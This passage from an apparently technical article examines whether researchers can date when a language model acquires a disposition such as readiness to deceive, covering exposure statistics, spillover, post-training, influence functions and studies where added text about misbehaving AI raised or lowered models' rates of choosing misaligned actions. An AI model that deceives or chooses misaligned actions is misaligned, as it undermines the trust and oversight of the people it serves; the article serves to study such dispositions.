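The methods described so far start from a text that entered training at a known step. A disposition, such as a readiness to deceive, probably comes from many texts. To find when it arose in the same way, a researcher would need a list of the texts that bear on it, a point in training when the model's exposure to them rose sharply, and a test that gives reliable scores at checkpoints on both sides of that point. In a shuffled run, no such point exists for any common kind of text, because every stretch of training contains much the same mixture.

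### Exposure as a clock

Suppose that 0.1% of the sequences in a Pythia run bear on some trait. They might be stories in which a machine lies, for example. The model trains on 1,024,000 sequences between two regular checkpoints, so each interval holds about 1,024 relevant ones. The shuffle decides where each one falls, so the count varies between intervals like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Its standard deviation is

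$$\sqrt{1{,}024{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999} \approx 32.$$

After $k$ intervals, the model has trained on about $1{,}024k$ relevant sequences, with a standard deviation of $32\sqrt{k}$. The total grows faster than its random variation, so the relative variation shrinks:

$$\frac{32\sqrt{k}}{1{,}024k} = \frac{1}{32\sqrt{k}}.$$

After 50 intervals, the total is 51,200 plus or minus 226, a variation of 0.44%.

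Exposure therefore rises almost linearly with training steps. Over a full run, the number of relevant sequences seen by each checkpoint would have a correlation above 0.9999 with the step number, so knowing the exact count would add little. Grammar, general knowledge and the ability to follow a question also improve as training proceeds. If the trait strengthens during training, a researcher couldn't tell from the data whether the relevant texts or one of these other changes was responsible.

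There is no useful "before" either. Each batch holds about one relevant sequence, so by step 8 the model has almost certainly trained on at least one, long before it can write a sentence. The table shows how rare a kind of text has to be before chance creates real differences in exposure:

| Share of sequences that bear on the trait | Number per 1,000 steps | Total after 50,000 steps | Average wait for the first |
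|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,240 ± 101 | 512,000 ± 0.1% | Under one step |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,024 ± 32 | 51,200 ± 0.4% | About one step |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 ± 3 | 512 ± 4% | About 100 steps |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 5 ± 44% | About 9,800 steps |

The traits people most want to date to a point in training are probably near the top of the table. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a blocklist to remove text about AI systems and hostile non-human minds from a training corpus, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. A blocklist catches many irrelevant documents, but even a tenth of that share would be close to the table's first row.

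A researcher could check whether the trait grows more when an interval happens to hold 1,056 relevant sequences than when it holds 992. Suppose the trait score rises by 50 points over the run and every relevant sequence contributes equally. Each sequence then adds 0.00034 points, and 32 more than average add 0.011. If the change in score between checkpoints has random noise of one point, which would be low for a behavioral test, detecting the relationship would take about 66,000 intervals, or some 460 complete runs.

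A second seed doesn't help separate exposure from training time, because both runs have seen nearly the same amount of a common kind of text at every checkpoint. After 50 intervals, their totals would typically differ by about 320 out of 51,200. If a trait appears at the same step in both runs, as the shift toward words for men did in PolyPythias, it probably doesn't depend on the order of particular documents.

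### Spillover from related text

Even a rare kind of text is hard to study if other texts affect the model in the same way. In Banaei and colleagues' OLMo 2 re-run, arXiv papers that were never inserted still gained 0.0421 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 that a paper's own insertion added. A separate pool of uninserted papers gained 0.0440, so the result doesn't depend on which papers the team held out.

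Uninserted Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and StackExchange posts 0.0066. The source that supplied about 90% of the inserted tokens gained the most, as one would expect if related text caused the gains. The smaller sources fit this pattern less well. The team inserted more text from edited Wikipedia pages than from ordinary ones, but uninserted edited pages gained less (0.0044).

Spillover is a nuisance in a study of memorization, and comparing inserted papers with similar uninserted ones subtracts most of it. But a change in disposition is itself spillover, because it affects how the model responds to text and situations it did not train on. Comparing texts the model trained on with texts it didn't therefore removes the effect the researcher wants to measure.

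Using an unrelated comparison group preserves the shared effect but makes its source unclear. When Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 uninserted arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, their test falsely identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Someone looking for the source of a trait could similarly attribute a change to one set of documents when related documents caused it.

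A document's effect also weakens when the test uses a different version of its text. For papers that the team inserted as LaTeX-derived text, the effect was about 35% as large (confidence interval 10% to 53%) when they scored the PDF text instead. A question about behavior usually shares far less wording with a training document than two versions of a paper share with each other, so a single document's effect on the answer may be much smaller still.

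### Traits that depend on abilities

The model also has to be capable of showing a trait before a test can detect it. The Pythia arithmetic results illustrate how misleading the date of appearance can be. Biderman and colleagues found these gaps in multiplication accuracy between the most and least frequent numbers, with four solved examples per problem:

| Model | Gap at step 13,000 | Gap at step 65,000 | Gap at step 143,000 |
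|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 8.6 points |
| 1B | 7.8 points | 12.8 points | 12.8 points |
| 2.8B | 12.6 points | 34.4 points | 66.0 points |
| 12B | 13.2 points | 47.0 points | 75.6 points |

All four models had identical exposure at every step, but they differed in how well they could multiply. If a readiness to deceive depends on an ability such as keeping track of what someone else knows, that readiness may first appear when the model acquires the ability, even if the texts from which it learned to use the ability deceptively came much earlier.

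Questionnaires also require the model to be able to answer in their format. Tice and colleagues tested their models on 4,174 short scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. They included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in mid-training to familiarize the models with the format. If they had compared a checkpoint from before that stage with one from after it, part of any change could have come from learning the format.

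They also averaged each score over eight versions of the prompt, using four wordings with both answer orders. Swapping the order matters because a weak model may choose the first option regardless of the question. After averaging, such a model scores exactly 50%, the same as a model that guesses at random or one with strong preferences that happen to divide evenly. A score that moves away from 50% during training may therefore mean only that the model has started responding to the content of the questions. To check this, a researcher can ask questions in the same format that are unrelated to the trait, and use only checkpoints that answer them well.

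### What post-training keeps

Most people encounter a model only after post-training, the further training that turns it into an assistant. Banaei and colleagues put their model and its control through Ai2's full post-training recipe: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, then direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally two stages of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

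| Stage | Average effect of one exposure (nats per token) | Correlation with the mid-training effects, pair by pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 1 |
| SFT | 0.0155 | 0.59 |
| DPO | 0.0199 | 0.34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.32 |

At the end of training, 89% of the average effect after mid-training remained. The relative effects of individual documents changed much more. The correlation between their effects after mid-training and their final effects was 0.32, so the earlier effects predict only about 10% of the variation in the final ones. Detection also became much harder for StackExchange posts but slightly easier for full arXiv papers.

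This result suggests that it will be hard to trace an assistant's disposition to particular pretraining documents. Even a perfect list of the documents that most affected the base model could omit many of those that most affected the assistant. The result concerns the likelihood of exact text, and nobody has shown that documents' effects on behavior change in the same way. But there is no obvious reason to expect those effects to be more stable.

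### Changing the pronouns

Experiments that have shifted dispositions changed the amount or placement of a lot of text. In the Pythia pronoun experiment described earlier, changing pronouns in the last 7% of training reduced the WinoBias score of all four models and reversed the bias of the largest. Biderman and colleagues also changed the last 21%, about 30,000 steps, for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which also lowered its score.

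The altered models also preferred the more stereotyped sentence in CrowS-Pairs less often. This reduction was largest in the larger models, which had started with more bias. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, dropped only slightly, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the reduction.

The experiment is good evidence that pronoun frequencies late in training affect the finished model's bias, but it doesn't show when the original bias arose. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary pronouns for the first 93% of the run, and changing them in the last 7% was enough to reverse its score. An equally long change in the middle of training might have had the same effect, or the later ordinary text might have undone it. Finding out would require making the same replacement at several points and continuing each run to the end. When Nadkarni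 and colleagues swapped pronouns early in OLMo 2's training, they tested the model immediately afterwards, so their result doesn't show whether the effect would have lasted through the rest of training.

### Adding text about AI behavior

Tice and colleagues studied a disposition more relevant to AI safety, testing whether training on text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model more likely to choose misaligned actions when asked to act as an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training.

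They trained one model on the ordinary data and a second on the same data without the documents flagged by the blocklist. They trained two more on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents (written by other language models), which made up about 1% of the tokens. The synthetic documents for one of these models described AI systems choosing aligned actions in high-stakes situations, and those for the other described AI systems choosing misaligned actions.

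The team had generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of the test questions, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question. These questions came from articles about AI safety. Another 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
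| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is better evidence of a disposition, because success on the article questions could come from training on very similar scenarios. Aligned examples also had a large effect on the textbook questions, but misaligned examples had no effect on them, so the rise from 45% to 51% on the article questions may reflect familiarity with those scenarios. It could also be a move toward indifference, since random answers would score 50%.

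Differences between the models remained after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with aligned examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data. The model with misaligned examples chose misaligned actions more often than the ordinary one before post-training but less often afterward, so a base model's score would have been a poor guide to the assistant's. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behavior may make it easier for post-training to target.

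They also varied the placement of the synthetic text:

| Placement | Synthetic tokens | Share of the text in that period |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | About 5.5 billion | 1% |
| Mid-training only | About 500 million | 1% |
| An extra stage at the very end | About 500 million | 50% |

In the base models, later placement led to larger changes in both directions. After post-training, the model with aligned examples throughout the run made the fewest misaligned choices, at 13.2%. The model that saw them only in the late extra stage did almost as well, at 15.2%, with about one-eleventh as much aligned text.

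This comes closer to testing timing than a shuffled run can, because the researchers chose when the relevant text appeared. But the extra stage was also much denser in synthetic text than mid-training was, and the model that saw the text throughout training saw far more of it in total. A cleaner comparison would insert the same 500 million tokens at the same density at several points in training.

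Tice and colleagues trained each model once, at around 20,000 GPU-hours per run, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary between seeds. Their error bars cover only variation across prompts. The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is probably too large to be seed noise, but the 2-point gap between the two placements could easily be.

One result is a particular problem for dating a trait by exposure. The model trained on misaligned examples throughout appeared to become more aligned during mid-training, even as it trained on more of them. A researcher who plotted exposure against the trait over that period would have concluded that the examples made the model better behaved.

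### Effects that appear only later

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied another way a before-and-after comparison can miss an effect. They trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages: general pretraining, post-training on a target dataset, and fine-tuning on something unrelated. For some models, they also mixed part of the target dataset into pretraining. The target dataset was either text about music or instructions with answers.

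In the main controlled test, 135-million-parameter models were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens, then post-trained on 30 to 300 million tokens of music text until they stopped improving. Some of the models had already seen part of the music data in pretraining. Immediately after post-training, these models had almost the same loss on music as the others. After all the models were fine-tuned on chemistry text, those with early exposure retained more of what they had learned about music, and their advantage grew with the share of the music data they had seen in pretraining.

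These models had also seen the music data more times in total, so the team repeated the test with exactly one pass over it, divided between pretraining and post-training. With the amount of text fixed, moving more of it into pretraining made the immediate result worse but improved retention after the chemistry fine-tuning.

Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer linear network. Each feature's strength is the product of two weights, and the update to each weight is proportional to the other. If both are zero, neither can grow. Without early exposure, pretraining never develops the features needed only for the target data, so post-training has to alter features that other tasks also use. Later fine-tuning overwrites those shared features. With a little early exposure, the network develops separate features for the target data, and fine-tuning on unrelated text does not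 change them.

Real language models rarely have features at exactly zero, so this is only a possible explanation of what happened in the larger networks. The study measured loss because task accuracy was noisy and close to chance in models this small, so it bears only indirectly on dispositions. More generally, it shows that a timing study that finds no change at the next checkpoint can't rule out an effect that appears after further training.

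### Cases narrow enough for timing

Timing analyses may still work for behavior tied to a few texts or to a real change in the data mixture. A rare name is probably the best case. If a name appears in five sequences of a Pythia run, the first appearance comes after about 24,000 steps on average, so there are plenty of earlier checkpoints. A researcher could measure the probability the model assigns to favorable and unfavorable descriptions of that person before and after each appearance.

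A single name would be far too noisy, so the study would need hundreds of names whose first appearances are scattered across the run, with names that appear later as the comparison group. It would also need to search for nicknames and indirect references. The study can't ignore earlier mentions, because Nadkarni and colleagues found that OLMo 2 still learned many facts after they removed the latest documents mentioning both names.

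Suppose a model tends to decline requests with an unusual phrase. If the phrase is rare in the training data, a researcher can track its probability after new prompts during training and compare it with equally rare phrases that the shuffle placed later. The researcher also has to search the training data for variants of the wording. A jump in probability after exposure would show where the model got the phrase, but its willingness to decline requests could have another source.

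A burst of related text would break the steady rise in exposure, but a proper shuffle hardly ever produces one. With 1,024 relevant sequences per interval, only about one Pythia run in ten would have an interval with even a 10% surplus. A large burst therefore suggests a loader fault or a deliberate insertion, and it should be visible in a plot of the topic's share over time.

The burst also has to be large or recent to matter. Doubling the number of relevant sequences for one interval adds only 2% to the total after 50 intervals. Because a burst is a single event, anything else that changed in the same steps could explain the result. The researcher needs either several separate bursts or a training run restarted from the checkpoint before the burst, with the extra text spread out.

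Training content changes most sharply at stage boundaries, but other things change there too. At the start of mid-training, Tice and colleagues changed the data, raised the learning rate again and extended the context window from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. If a trait score jumps at such a boundary, the researcher needs two branches from the last checkpoint before it. Both should have the new learning rate, sequence length and general mixture, but only one should include the suspect texts. Several seeds per branch would show how much the jump varies by chance. For OLMo 2, the released mid-training runs with different data orders already serve this purpose.

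### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's behavior would change if one training text had counted slightly more. It doesn't need exposure to vary over time, so the clock problem doesn't apply. Write $f(\theta)$ for a behavior score, such as the log-odds that a model with weights $\theta$ chooses a deceptive answer over an honest one, and $L(z;\theta)$ for its loss on a text $z$. If the weight of that text in the average training loss increases by a small amount $\epsilon$, the score changes by approximately

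$$\Delta f \approx -\epsilon\, \nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z;\theta).$$

Here $\nabla$ denotes a gradient, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. The text's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would move the weights. The inverse Hessian reduces that movement in directions where the rest of the data tightly constrains the weights. The gradient of $f$ then converts the movement into a change in behavior.

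If a model has a single weight, the curvature is 2 and the text's gradient is −4, the weight would rise by $2\epsilon$. With 1,000 training texts, one extra copy of this text makes $\epsilon$ 0.001, so the weight would rise by 0.002.

Biderman and colleagues proposed combining influence functions with Pythia's record of the training data to study bias. Because the data order is known, a researcher can compute a text's gradient at the checkpoint just before its batch, rather than only at the final weights, and multiply it by the learning rate at that step. This estimates how the text changed the behavior when the model trained on it, but not how much of that change survived later training.

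The formula is accurate only for small changes near a point where training has converged, and language model training usually stops before then. The Hessian of a model with billions of weights is also far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. Calculating a gradient for every sequence in a Pythia run takes about as much compute as the run itself. In practice, a researcher would score a random sample or a preselected set, and a preselected set can leave out the texts that matter.

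A ranking of texts for a broad trait may also look more informative than it is. If 146,000 sequences each contribute a little, the hundred with the highest scores could together account for almost none of the trait. The scores describe the model at the checkpoints used, so they would miss delayed effects like those in the study by Feng and colleagues. Post-training could also change the ranking.

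The models trained by Tice and colleagues would make a good test because their training data contains a known set of documents that changed the disposition. In the model with aligned examples, those documents make up about 1% of the text. If an influence method works, they should make up far more than 1% of the texts it ranks as most reducing misaligned choices, and a smaller share of those it ranks as increasing them. As a harder test, removing the highest-ranked texts and retraining should change the behavior more than removing the same number of random texts on the same subject.
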